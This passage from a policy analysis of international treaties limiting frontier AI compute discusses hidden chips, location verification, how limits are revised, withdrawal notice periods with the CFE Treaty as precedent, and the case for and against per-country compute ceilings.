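A deliberate violator could also hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them. A state could also exceed a country-wide ceiling by 100,000 H100-equivalents using a hundred sites of 1,000 each, all too small for satellites to pick out. Chips in scattered sites are less useful for training one large model but can still run many copies of an existing one.

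Inspectors could close part of this gap if the chips reported their own positions. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests enforcing limits on hardware by combining location checks with a central register. This would be easiest for newly made chips. Owners of existing chips could decline to install the necessary software, and a capable government might defeat it.

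### Revising the limits

Russia got relief from the flank limits only after it had broken them, partly because 30 states had to approve a revision. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would be much easier to revise. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Amendments to the treaty itself would need only the consensus of the council, which would at first consist of the United States and China.

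This would work reasonably well for technical thresholds, which may need to fall quickly as training methods improve, but it would be a poor way to set ceilings for other countries. India or Brazil could recommend a change but could not vote on it, so the two largest powers would in effect decide how much computing power everyone else could have. Middle-tier governments objected to much the same thing in the US rule of 2025. Countries with a ceiling would need at least a vote on changes to it.

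In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that a good condition for relaxing a limit on AI training should reflect whether the danger has fallen, leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have a precedent, in that order of importance. These aims conflict. It is easy to verify that five years have passed, for example, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better indicator of the danger but is harder to judge.

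Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the term preparing to race, a weakness Finke recognises in fixed terms generally.

The parties could make the conditions for raising a country's ceiling more specific by basing them on the reason for the ceiling. If the concern is seizure, for instance, they could allow more foreign-owned chips in the country once inspectors had confirmed that the owners could disable them remotely.

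### Leaving the agreement

Finke proposes that a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to match the leading members and started building a data centre for them, members that gave notice then would be free of the limits by the time it was ready. If no outsider could realistically compete, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause.

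Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. This longer period protects the remaining members from the departing state, whereas Finke's shorter one protects a member that needs to respond to an outsider.

The location of the chips matters more than the length of the notice period. A state with a million H100-equivalents at home could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 12 days, whether it had given four months' notice or twelve. Notice gives other states time to negotiate or threaten sanctions, but it does not slow the run once it starts. Removing the chips would slow it, but a government determined to withdraw has little reason to cooperate with their removal. This is the strongest argument for keeping some of each state's computing capacity in other countries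 from the start.

The agreement would also have to give the owners of foreign chips in the departing state a right to remove or disable them before the notice period ended. Otherwise, a state could use withdrawal to seize the chips legally. The agreement should specify whether a state may suspend its obligations and which rights it would lose by doing so, because Russia suspended the CFE Treaty for years while keeping its seat in the Joint Consultative Group.

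### Whether limits by country are worth the trouble

The case against location limits is that they would make an agreement much harder to reach and add little safety. If inspectors can check what every large cluster is doing, it matters less which country the cluster is in. If they can't, a state can also hide chips that would put it over its ceiling. Negotiators would have to argue over a ceiling for every country, and a dispute about India's could hold up a ban on dangerous training that India already supported.

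The figures would also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, a ceiling that gave a year's warning at first would give four months' warning a year later. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow progress in training methods dramatically, so new limits by country would not solve this problem.

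The main reply is that monitoring may fail, and other governments would then need time to respond. Inspectors can report a banned training run, but they cannot stop a government that expels them and carries on. Its options then depend on how many chips it controls. The reply is convincing for countries that host large amounts of foreign-owned computing, because a territorial ceiling directly limits what their governments could seize. It is weaker for the United States, which would have to give up most of its capacity to meet a ceiling low enough to delay a breakout by months.

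Countries would still argue over shares if the agreement left out ceilings. If the coalition limited chip production, someone would have to decide who could buy the chips, and without a rule most would go to the richest companies. Governments left with very little computing power might then have less reason to stay in the agreement.

A reasonable first agreement would require both the owner's state and the host state to declare every large cluster, and would cap foreign-owned computing in each host country. National ceilings could wait until the declarations had produced a reliable count. The CFE negotiators also exchanged figures on their forces before the treaty's limits took effect, but tank numbers could not grow as fast as AI computing, which can double in seven months. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore need a temporary limit on new chips while they counted the existing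 ones.
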